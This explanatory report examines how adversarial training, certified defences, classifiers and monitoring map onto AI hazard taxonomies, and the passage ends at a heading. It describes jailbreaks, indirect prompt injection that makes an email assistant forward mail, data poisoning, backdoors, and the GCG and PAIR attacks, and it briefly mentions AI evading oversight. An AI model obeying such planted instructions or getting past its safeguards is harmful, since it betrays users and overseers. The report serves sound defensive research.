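# How far adversarial robustness techniques can address the hazards in AI risk taxonomies

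## What are robustness techniques, and what is a hazard taxonomy?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when an opponent chooses its inputs, training data or other conditions to make it fail. Developers improve it with robustness techniques, such as training models on known attacks, proving limits on what an attacker can achieve, and placing filters and monitors around the finished product. A hazard taxonomy is an organised list of the ways AI may cause harm, from help with weapons to job loss, used to plan tests and safeguards. How far robustness techniques can address a hazard depends on how that hazard arises.

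In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini gave a simple example from the time of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Someone asks the model how to kill all humans, and it refuses. The person then rewords a forbidden question, perhaps as part of a bedtime story or with an odd string of characters at the end, and the model answers. Such a rewording is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The model behaves well on ordinary inputs but badly on inputs someone has chosen because they make it fail. The example doesn't specify who the person is, how many rewordings they tried first, or whether the answer was of any use to them.

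### Threat models and points of attack

Calling a system robust only makes sense relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, lists four possible goals for attackers of generative systems: making the system unavailable to other users, making it produce output that is wrong or serves the attacker, extracting private information from it, and getting round the owner's restrictions on its use. Jailbreakers usually pursue the last of these.

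An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from "white-box" to "black-box". A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output) and any defences. A black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Testers use white-box attacks to find the worst case, even for models on a company's servers, where such attacks may seem unrealistic. White-box attacks are the normal case for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The distinction is not strict, because an attack developed on a model the attacker can inspect will sometimes work on one they cannot.

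Finally, attackers differ in which parts of a system they can access. Most people can access only the inputs. They can type a jailbreak, or they can plant instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will later read for someone else, which is called indirect prompt injection. Language models are prone to this because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command.

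An attacker may instead target the training data. Developers collect text and images from across the internet, and some public datasets are mostly lists of links, so an attacker can buy a listed web domain and change its content. The attacker may want to degrade the model generally or to plant a backdoor, a trigger phrase that sets off behaviour that doesn't otherwise appear. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which just 250 malicious documents were enough.

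The third target is the model's weights. A supplier can release a model with a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived further training by the customer. Anyone with the weights of an open model can also train it to stop refusing requests. A model that withstands every rewording of a question may therefore give no protection against a person who can retrain it.

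### From altered images to agents

Research on adversarial attacks is older than the systems it now studies. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on inputs to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and attacks on training data to 2006. The field grew substantially after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to fool image classifiers. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its error, whereas this attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to increase the error. In Carlini's example, a model correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change too slight for people to notice, it labels the picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers soon extended such attacks to physical objects, using printed glasses frames to mislead face recognition and stickers to mislead a road-sign classifier.

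Researchers then proposed many defences, and most were broken. One group broke 13 published defences in a single paper. Carlini broke a defence from a leading security conference that had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. Its developers' own attack seemed only to raise that figure. He changed one character in the code to make the attack search in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. By his account, researchers had written some nine thousand papers on this one problem, and the best results on a standard image test had stopped improving.

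Robustness is harder to check in language models than in image classifiers. An image classifier fails when it assigns the wrong label, and the search for such failures is automatic. No formula can identify every text that contains usable instructions for a bomb, and words can't be changed by small degrees as pixels can. Carlini allowed that text might be the easier problem, because it gives an attacker far fewer dimensions to manipulate, but he doubted that anyone could tell whether a defence had worked. Automation has since made some of this checking possible. Vassilev and colleagues describe set-ups in which one model writes the attacks, a second receives them and a third judges the result.

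Agents, the latest step, are programs that repeatedly call a language model, use its output to operate tools such as a browser or code interpreter, and feed the results back to the model. A successful attack on an agent can produce actions as well as text. For example, researchers have shown that a planted message can make an email assistant forward its user's mail to the attacker.

### What the techniques change

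In adversarial training, developers generate attacks against a model during training and teach it to respond correctly to them, such as by labelling the altered cat as a cat or refusing the reworded request. Formally, they minimise the error that the worst permitted attack can cause. Training on stronger attacks makes the model withstand more afterwards. The method takes a lot of computation, and image models usually lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Developers also have to hope that resistance to the attacks they thought of will extend to others.

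Certified defences add a guarantee that holds only for a stated set of attacks. In randomised smoothing, the best-known method, the system classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, no small change to the input can overturn the vote, and the developer can calculate from the margin how large a change the guarantee covers. Smoothing is applied when the model is in use. Formal verification, which proves properties of a trained network by logical methods, is done between training and use, and Vassilev and colleagues report that it scales poorly to large networks. Some certified defences protect against poisoned training data. Developers split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, so that a few poisoned samples can corrupt only a few votes.

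Classifier safeguards change the system around a model without changing the model or what anyone can prove about it. A separate model, or a probe that reads the main model's internal signals, examines requests and answers while people use the product and blocks the dangerous ones. It may also block legitimate ones, which is called over-refusal. Developers increasingly stack several safeguards so that an attack must defeat them all, which is called defence in depth. Two layers that each let through one attack in ten will together let through one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if both miss the same attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection models are open to attack themselves and may fail where the main model fails.

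Monitoring means watching inputs, outputs, actions or accounts, during use or afterwards, to detect and stop harm. It belongs to robustness only in a broad sense, because reviewing logs and closing an attacker's account leaves the model as easy to fool as before. NIST's taxonomy nonetheless includes monitoring among the mitigations for attacks by prompting, and Bengio and colleagues, in *Second Key Update*, treat it as a separate layer, after training and deployment. There is good reason to include it, since harm depends on what the whole deployed system lets a person do. A provider who cuts off an attacker after the tenth try has prevented harm if the eleventh would have worked.

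### Counting successful attacks

Most results in the field are attack success rates (ASRs). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define an ASR as the fraction of attacks that a judge deems successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another language model, and any of these can be wrong. An ASR also depends on which harmful requests the testers chose and what they allowed the attacker to do. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore accept a comparison between two ASRs only if both are valid measurements of comparable quantities. They give the parallel of a drug trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Medical researchers would spot that error at once, but jailbreak researchers make the equivalent one fairly often.

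Much of the trouble comes from the number of tries. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 63% after 100 tries and above 99% after 500. To keep that chance below 10% over 100 tries, a developer would need to reduce p to about 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection succeeded within ten tries about half the time, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. If the tries are independent, that corresponds to a p of roughly 7%.

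Real attempts are not independent, however, and the departures from independence do not all shift the success rate in the same direction. One departure arises because some requests are harder to break than others. Suppose that an average success rate of 1% comes from one request in a hundred that always gets an answer and ninety-nine that never do. The rate then stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries. If instead half the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half none, the rate reaches about 43% after 100 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts then falls in proportion to N^−α, where α describes how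 many requests are very hard to break. With α at 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut that share by a factor of about 2.5.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that only made simple alterations to the text was less successful than a more elaborate one on the first try, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Comparing attacks by single-try ASR can therefore misidentify the more dangerous one.

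Their model assumes that repeated attempts at the same request are independent. In practice, an attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the formula implies. But similar rewordings tend to fail for the same reason, and a provider may close the account partway through, both of which make persistence less effective.

Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. The usual rule counts a request as a success for the attacker if any attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting it only if every attempt works, to test how reliable an attack is. Over ten independent attempts, a jailbreak that works half the time scores 99.9% under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The first rule suits the most serious hazards better, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one success. The second better suits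 the case of a criminal who wants to build a dependable service on a jailbreak.

### Hazards, risks and two kinds of list

A hazard is a way in which AI may cause harm. NIST uses "risk" for a measure that combines the extent to which a possible event threatens someone or something with the severity of the outcome. Help with making a pathogen is a hazard even if nobody has asked for it. The risk depends on how many people would try, how often they would get an answer, how much the answer would add to what they could find elsewhere, and how many people the result could kill. An attack success rate (ASR) provides information about only the second of these factors.

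Taxonomies in this area classify either attacks or harms. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by type of system, stage of development, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They deliberately leave open which kinds of misuse a developer wants to prevent, since the same attacks tend to work for many of them, and they exclude failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups harms into malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliability, and loss of control over AI systems) and systemic risks, including effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

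Robustness techniques and hazards do not correspond one to one. The same jailbreak may produce a fraudulent letter, malware or advice on a toxin, so a defence that stops it helps with several hazards. One harm can also have several causes. A model may leak private data because an attacker has planted an instruction in a document, or because a user asks and the model repeats what is in its context. A filter for planted instructions does not prevent the second kind of leak.

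Carlini gives a reason to expect that work on defending against attackers has wider benefits. An attacker's search estimates the worst case, and if someone trying to cause a failure cannot do so, chance alone will not either. This is a fair argument for accidents, such as a model that happens to deceive its user, provided the testers looked for that failure under conditions at least as varied as those of real use. It does not apply when a worker loses a job to a system that is doing exactly what its owner wants.

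## How many of the listed hazards involve an adversary at all?

How many hazards involve an adversary depends heavily on the list. Somebody could cause most of the hazards in a list of harmful chatbot outputs by attacking the chatbot, but a list that extends to unemployment and electricity use includes many hazards that involve no attacker.

The broadest list is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere compiled from existing lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) describes an edition, current to March 2025, with 1,612 entries from 65 documents. The database has since grown to more than 1,700 entries from 74 frameworks, according to *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. On average, a source document covered only 8 of the repository's 24 kinds of risk, and none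 covered them all.

The researchers classified the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy records who or what causes the harm (a human, an AI system, or something else), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy groups the entries by kind of harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The 24 kinds of risk are subdomains of these.

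Other lists are narrower because they serve narrower purposes. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its four systemic risks, which *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses, are harmful manipulation, cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, built its AILuminate benchmark around twelve hazards in chatbots' answers, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation and unqualified specialist advice. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is closer in breadth to the MIT list and groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

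All twelve AILuminate hazards concern something a system might write, so a filter on its answers could in principle help with any of them. That scope is sensible for a test of chatbots, but judging robustness techniques against this list alone would overstate their reach, because the list leaves out most of the hazards they can't address.

### Sorting the MIT subdomains

The causal taxonomy classifies risks by intent, but its share of intentional risks doesn't measure how many involve an adversary. In the edition with 1,612 entries, 34% of the risks were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and the intent was unclear in the sources for the remaining 31%. "Intentional" here covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. If an employer replaces staff with software to save money, the job losses count as intentional because the employer expects them, even though nobody has attacked anything.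 The party with the goal may also be an AI system, since the researchers attributed 41% of entries to AI and 39% to humans.

The table below uses a different rule. An adversary is a person or group that deliberately uses an AI system to harm others, or interferes with one to make it fail. An adversary is *essential* if the harm in MIT's definition could not occur without one, and *possible* if the harm can occur with or without one and an attack is a realistic route to it. *None* means the harm arises from the ordinary ways in which people design, use, own or regulate AI. These classes are an editorial reading of MIT's definitions, as MIT's researchers do not sort their subdomains this way. The percentages are the shares of entries that Slattery and colleagues report.

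| MIT subdomain | Share of entries | Adversary | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | Essential | Someone has to exploit the weakness |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | Essential | Someone runs the campaign or does the watching |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | Essential | Someone develops or uses the weapon |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | Essential | Someone seeks an advantage over a victim |
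| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | Possible | Systems fail in unusual conditions, which an attacker can also create |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | Possible | A jailbreaker can seek it out, and an ordinary user can meet it by chance |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 7% | Possible | Faulty training can cause the conflict, and so could a planted backdoor |
| Compromise of privacy | 5% | Possible | A model can leak or infer personal data with or without an attack |
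| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 4% | Possible | Misuse, misaligned systems or accidents can turn them into harm |
| False or misleading information | 3% | Possible | Models make errors unaided, and an attacker can induce more |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | Possible | Agents can fail together by chance or because someone exploits them |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 1% | Possible | Personalised content can divide audiences without a propagandist's help |
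| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | None | Models learn unequal treatment from data and design |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | None | Users trust or depend on a system too much |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | None | Owners of powerful systems gain from their success |
| Governance failure | 4% | None | Rules and oversight lag behind development |
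| Environmental harm | 4% | None | Data centres and hardware use energy and materials |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | None | People hand over decisions |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 3% | None | Employers automate work |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 3% | None | People cannot explain a system's decisions |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2% | None | AI output competes with human work |
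| Unequal performance across groups | 1% | None | A system works less well for some groups |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | None | Developers or states rush to release systems |
| AI welfare and rights | <1% | None | The concern is how people treat AI systems |

An adversary is essential in 4 of the 24 subdomains, possible in 8 and absent from 12. These groups contain about 23%, 40% and 35% of the entries, respectively. The total falls short of 100% because of rounding and because the researchers assigned some entries to a domain but not a subdomain.

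Some of these placements are debatable. MIT's definition of overreliance includes cases where people exploit a user's trust to extract information, and someone could poison training data to make a model discriminate. Both subdomains are under "none" because the harm commonly arises without an adversary. Moving them to "possible" would change the counts to 4, 10 and 10.

The categories for weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, place a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to wield AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if misuse, misalignment or accident could each produce it. They accept that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Autonomous weapons are also hard to classify, because a weapon that malfunctions and picks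 the wrong target causes harm its operator did not intend.

Even when a hazard requires an adversary, robustness techniques may not apply. A government that uses its own AI system for mass surveillance is an adversary of the people it watches, but it doesn't need to trick the system. Defences against attackers have the clearest role in the four subdomains, though that doesn't mean they work there.

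### Counts and severity

A count of list entries shows how often researchers have written about a hazard and how finely they have divided it. It doesn't measure severity. Competitive dynamics accounts for 1% of the entries in the MIT database, but experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues rated it as severe as anything else on the list.

The survey ran in late 2025 with 272 experts. Over three rounds, they estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm by 2030 at each of five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave reasons for their ratings and could revise both after seeing those of their peers. In the scenario where organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, three risks tied for the highest mean severity at 3.49: competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities,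 and weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Two of these five risks involve no adversary as the table defines it.

The differences at the top are too small to support a ranking. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval 15.1–27.5%) and power centralisation 18.0% (12.1–24.8%). These figures average opinions about events with little track record. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and an economic disruption could pass $100 billion well before a weapon killed a million people. The survey is still better evidence about priorities than the number of entries, and it doesn't support the idea that hazards without an attacker are the minor ones.

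The experts also considered a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe: weapons and cyberattacks (12%), dangerous capabilities (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). Three of the five involve no adversary. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops in the survey, so the experts thought hazards without an adversary could be reduced. Defences against attackers are unlikely to reduce them, though. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by the team behind the survey, suggests competition policy and labour protections for such risks, because guardrails on AI models alone may do little about them.

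According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*, the proportion of reported AI incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the proportion involving fraud, scams and manipulation. A language model classified the incidents, and the reports behind them are voluntary. The sample probably overrepresents incidents with an adversary, because the victim of a voice-cloning scam knows that a crime has taken place, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. The trend is a reason to take fraud seriously, but it doesn't show that discrimination or overreliance has become less common.

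### Discrimination and overreliance

Some hazards would remain even if a model were perfectly robust to adversaries. For example, an employer might train a model to score job applications, using past hiring decisions as examples of correct answers. Suppose past managers tended to prefer men to equally qualified women. A perfectly robust model would withstand an applicant hiding instructions in their CV to raise their score, or a rival firm tampering with the training examples, but it would still score women lower than equally qualified men.

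The reason is visible in the objective that developers minimise in adversarial training. In its standard form, they choose the model's weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with the maximum taken over all δ in Δ

Here x is an application, y is the answer that counts as correct, δ is an attacker's change to the application, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The function f is the model, L measures its error, and E is an average over the training examples. In the hiring case, y is what a past manager decided. A model that brought the expression down to zero would reproduce those decisions exactly, including their preference for men, whichever allowed change the attacker made. The expression contains no comparison between the scores of men and women with the same qualifications.

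The same holds for unequal performance. Suppose a speech recogniser makes errors on 2% of sentences from speakers of the majority dialect, who supply 90% of its input, and on 20% of sentences from everyone else. Its average error rate is 3.8%. Even with a proof that no attacker could raise that average, the error rate for minority speakers would still be ten times that for majority speakers.

An employer can address the bias in the scores by changing the training examples, comparing results across groups and letting applicants appeal. If they also make equal treatment part of the model's intended behaviour, robustness can keep an attacker from undoing the correction. But somebody first has to notice the bias and decide what fair treatment requires.

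Overreliance is less straightforward, since part of it involves the system going wrong. Slattery and colleagues describe a person in a mental health crisis who seeks psychotherapy from an AI system they have become attached to and receives insensitive or destructive advice. Nobody has attacked the system, and the danger would be lower if it handled such conversations better or were instructed to direct the person to human help.

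Attachment can cause harm even when the advice is good. Slattery and colleagues also list emotional dependence, withdrawal from human relationships and loss of the ability to make decisions independently. A model that always behaves as intended could contribute to all three if the developer designed the product to be warm and always available. A more dependable model may even encourage reliance, because people have fewer chances to learn caution.

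A developer could instead train the model to discourage dependence. Some users would then press it to drop that restraint, perhaps by asking it to play a devoted partner. These users mean no harm, but their requests put the same sort of pressure on the model as a jailbreaker's, and robustness would help the model resist it. In both examples, the hazard comes from the developer's choice of behaviour, and defences against attackers protect whatever behaviour the developer has chosen.

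### Does robustness reduce accidents?

A defender of robustness can reply that this separates attackers from accidents too sharply. The largest subdomain in MIT's taxonomy, lack of capability or robustness, covers systems that perform unreliably under varying conditions. Carlini argues that a worst-case search also covers failures that happen by chance, and this should apply here because rare weather, odd phrasing or a damaged sensor can cause the same failure that an attacker would look for.

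Developers, however, have attackers in mind when they choose which inputs a defence should cover, so the defence helps prevent accidents only to the extent that they resemble attacks. For an image classifier, the inputs might include every slight change to the pixels of a photograph, but not fog or a model of car that went on sale after training. For a chatbot, they might include disguised requests for weapons instructions, and learning to refuse those does nothing to correct a wrong dose in an answer about medicine.

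Some defences also make ordinary performance slightly worse, and ordinary use is much more common than attack. Suppose a system handles a million requests, of which a thousand are attacks, and a new defence cuts the success rate of attacks from 60% to 10% but raises the error rate on ordinary requests from 4% to 5%. There are then 500 fewer successful attacks and about 10,000 more ordinary errors. The developer should use the defence if the attackers were seeking help with a pathogen and the errors were clumsy sentences, but not if the attacks produced rude poems and the errors were medical.

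There is little evidence on how large the benefit for accidents is. Prandi and colleagues examined six widely used benchmarks and found none that systematically checks whether a model's answers survive small changes to the input or stay the same from one day to the next. In the MIT incident data, lack of capability or robustness accounted for a declining share of reported incidents between 2021 and 2025. This doesn't establish that such incidents became less common, because reported fraud grew faster over the same period, which would also lower their share.

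It seems reasonable to credit robustness techniques with reducing accidents somewhat in the eight subdomains where an adversary is possible but not needed. This reasoning does not apply to most of the twelve subdomains that involve no adversary.

### Where mitigation and testing effort goes

If half the subdomains involve no adversary, it matters whether other kinds of safeguard receive attention. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 proposed mitigations from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and researchers published between 2023 and 2025. They sorted them into four categories and left 16 unclassified:

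| Category | Mitigations | Share | Examples, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), monitoring after deployment (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), societal impact assessment (28), environmental impact management (11) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), incident reporting (30), user rights and recourse (19) |
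| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), security of models and infrastructure (32), content safety controls (22), model alignment (9) |

Robustness techniques fall mainly under model safety engineering, content safety controls and monitoring after deployment. These categories contain 110 mitigations, or 13% of the total, and not all of those are defences against attackers. Most mitigations in the frameworks are therefore of other kinds, but few address the hazards that robustness misses. Societal and environmental impact together have 39 entries, although data governance and user recourse also bear on discrimination.

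These counts need as much caution as the counts of risks. The researchers warn that a mitigation that appears often isn't necessarily important or widely adopted, and they did not assess whether the mitigations work. Two government documents, from the US and the UK, supplied 373 of the 831 entries, so the shares partly reflect how finely those two divide their advice. The scan also can't match effort to hazards directly, because only seven of the frameworks explicitly link their mitigations to risks, while two do so implicitly and four not at all.

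Prandi and colleagues looked instead at what existing benchmarks test. They took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, chosen mostly from those that leading developers cite, and had a language model label each one with the capabilities and tendencies in the EU Code that the question tests. Experts also labelled a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement.

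More than 100,000 of the questions concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods and about 56,000 concerned discriminatory bias, but only 31 concerned offensive cyber capabilities and 17 concerned CBRN weapons. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research, the capabilities most closely tied to loss of control. When the researchers grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks, 88.2% of the questions related to harmful manipulation and 0.4% to loss of control.

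Even the well-covered areas are covered more narrowly than they appear. Most of the 88.2% came from questions on falsehood and bias, and only 642 questions concerned the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Many of the falsehood questions were ordinary exam questions on which any wrong answer counted as a fabrication. A single benchmark supplied 96.4% of the bias questions, and it covers nine protected characteristics, mostly as Western societies understand them. Developers thus test heavily for discrimination, a hazard without an attacker, but mostly in one way.

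The zeros show a gap in the six public benchmarks. Developers also commission specialised evaluations, often confidential, as Prandi and colleagues note, so the zeros do not show that nobody tests for loss of control. The choice of benchmarks widened the gap too. Prandi and colleagues' survey of developers' reports found that OpenAI and Anthropic cited a biosecurity benchmark outside the six, so the count of 17 questions understates the testing those companies had disclosed on biological weapons.

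A question about pathogens measures what a model knows, but the risk from misuse also depends on whether a determined person can get the model to share that knowledge. Measuring this requires testers who change their approach after each refusal, so adding questions to a fixed list would not close the gap for hazards that involve an adversary.

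## How far does adversarial training make a model refuse dangerous requests?

Adversarial training makes a model refuse most of the attacks it has trained on and some that resemble them. It is much less effective against an attacker who tests the finished model and changes their approach until something works. The objective that developers minimise partly explains this.

### The objective and one round of training

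The objective in the hiring example above comes from work on image classifiers that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study from OpenAI, write it in a form that also covers text. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(f(t(x); θ), y) ], with the maximum taken over all t in T

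Here t is a change to the input x that does not change the correct answer y, and T is the set of changes the attacker may make. As before, f is the model and L is its error.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers run an attack and use the worst change it finds, which may be much milder than the worst one that exists. A low training error can therefore come from a robust model or a weak attack, and developers can't tell which from the training figures alone.

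Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, describe the procedure for simple classifiers, such as a spam filter built from a language model. Most of them work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. One round goes as follows:

1. Pick random emails from the training set and attack the current version of the filter. The attack searches for ten tokens (words or word fragments) that make the filter misjudge an email when they appear at its end.
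2. Add 200 of the attacked emails, with their correct labels, to a pool that grows from round to round.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the ordinary emails.
4. Train the filter on them, save a copy and start again with the new version.

After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

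### What is different about dangerous requests

The spam filter is a convenient case because a spam email with a few odd tokens at the end is still spam, as FAR.AI's earlier post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* points out. The right answer is known and the set T is easy to state. For a chatbot, T would have to contain every rewording, translation and cover story that leaves a dangerous request dangerous. Zaremba and colleagues note that developers can judge whether a particular rewording belongs in T, but can't search all of T in advance.

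The error L is also harder to define. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a common substitute, the likelihood that the model begins its answer with a phrase of agreement. A search can improve this measure in small steps. But a model that never opens with that phrase may still give dangerous instructions using other words.

Researchers usually leave the final judgement to an automated grader. The StrongREJECT grader, for example, records whether the model refused (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it is. The score is

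(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, a fluent and detailed answer scores 1, and a middling answer, rated 3 on both scales, scores 0.5. An ordinary attack success rate would count the middling answer as a full success.

Requests can be ambiguous, and no grader removes that ambiguity. Zaremba and colleagues found that even people often disagreed about whether an answer, for instance about how students plagiarise, was general information or usable help. An attacker can exploit this by removing any sign of bad intent from a question. The model may then answer in line with its developer's policy, and the grader may still count the answer as a successful attack.

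### Variants of the training

The most direct variant is to find jailbreaks that work and train the model to refuse them. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) automated this with two models. An attacker model rewrote harmful requests and received a reward equal to the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed answer and one for whether the answer still served the original purpose. Adding the scores instead would have let the attacker earn a good reward by turning the request into something harmless. The researchers gave the attacker no examples of known jailbreaks, so it had to find its own.

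The defender was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained it on about 800 plainly harmful requests, most of which it already refused, and about 800 rewordings that it had failed to refuse. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, raised its refusals of these rewordings from 0% to 48%. The researchers then sampled many answers from the partly trained model, kept the best refusals, and trained it on those and on ordinary helpful answers.

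Searching through text for attacks is slow. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the method as altering the activations to bring out a harmful answer, then training the model to resist the alteration. A related method alters the numbers that represent the input words, which is much faster than searching for text and still gives some protection against written jailbreaks. Activations can change by small degrees, as pixels can, so the original mathematics fits them better than it fits text. However, T now contains internal changes, which may not match those that real text can cause.

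Circuit breakers also work on the model's internal representations. Developers train the model to redirect the representations that lead to harmful answers, so that the answer breaks off or becomes useless. Developers hope that many differently worded attacks pass through similar representations, in which case they would not have to list the attacks.

A fourth variant, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about its written safety policy before it answers. In principle, a model that reasons from a rule can apply it to requests worded unlike any in its training data.

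### Attacks that were not in the training

CHASE gives fairly encouraging results on new attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender against five attack families it had not trained on, and its average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2%. They report that an otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family did not generalise this way, which suggests that the variety of attacks mattered.

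The reduction varied by attack, though, and was only 20–28% against PAIR, in which an attacking model reads each refusal and rewrites its request. The defender resisted every automated attack in a standard set that other researchers had prepared in advance, but the set's handwritten role-play jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time. These results come from a single cycle of training on one small model.

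Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern in their classifiers. Training against a strong attack also protected models of all sizes against a weaker attack that worked differently. When the attacker moved the extra tokens from the end of an email to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning of the email.

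Safety training can even raise the success rate of an attack it didn't cover. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested several open-weight models on 200 harmful requests, allowing ten steps per attack. Besides PAIR, it used a set of ready-made rewordings and GCG, a white-box search for a string of tokens to append to the request. The table shows the attack success rates for Tülu 3 after training on example conversations and again after later training that rewarded preferred answers and then correct ones. It also shows the rates for Qwen3-4B with and without extra reinforcement learning for safety.

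| Attack | Tülu 3, early version | Tülu 3, final version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31% | 54% | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 42% | 79% | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made rewordings | 50% | 90% | 86% | 83% |

The safety training reduced PAIR's success on Qwen3-4B but left the ready-made rewordings almost as effective as before, and GCG's success rate nearly doubled. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the developers having trained against attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings that no person would write. Separately, the Tülu 3 results show that later training for other purposes can undo earlier gains. A developer who measures robustness before the last stage of training may release a less robust model than the one they tested.

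### Attackers who adapt to the defence

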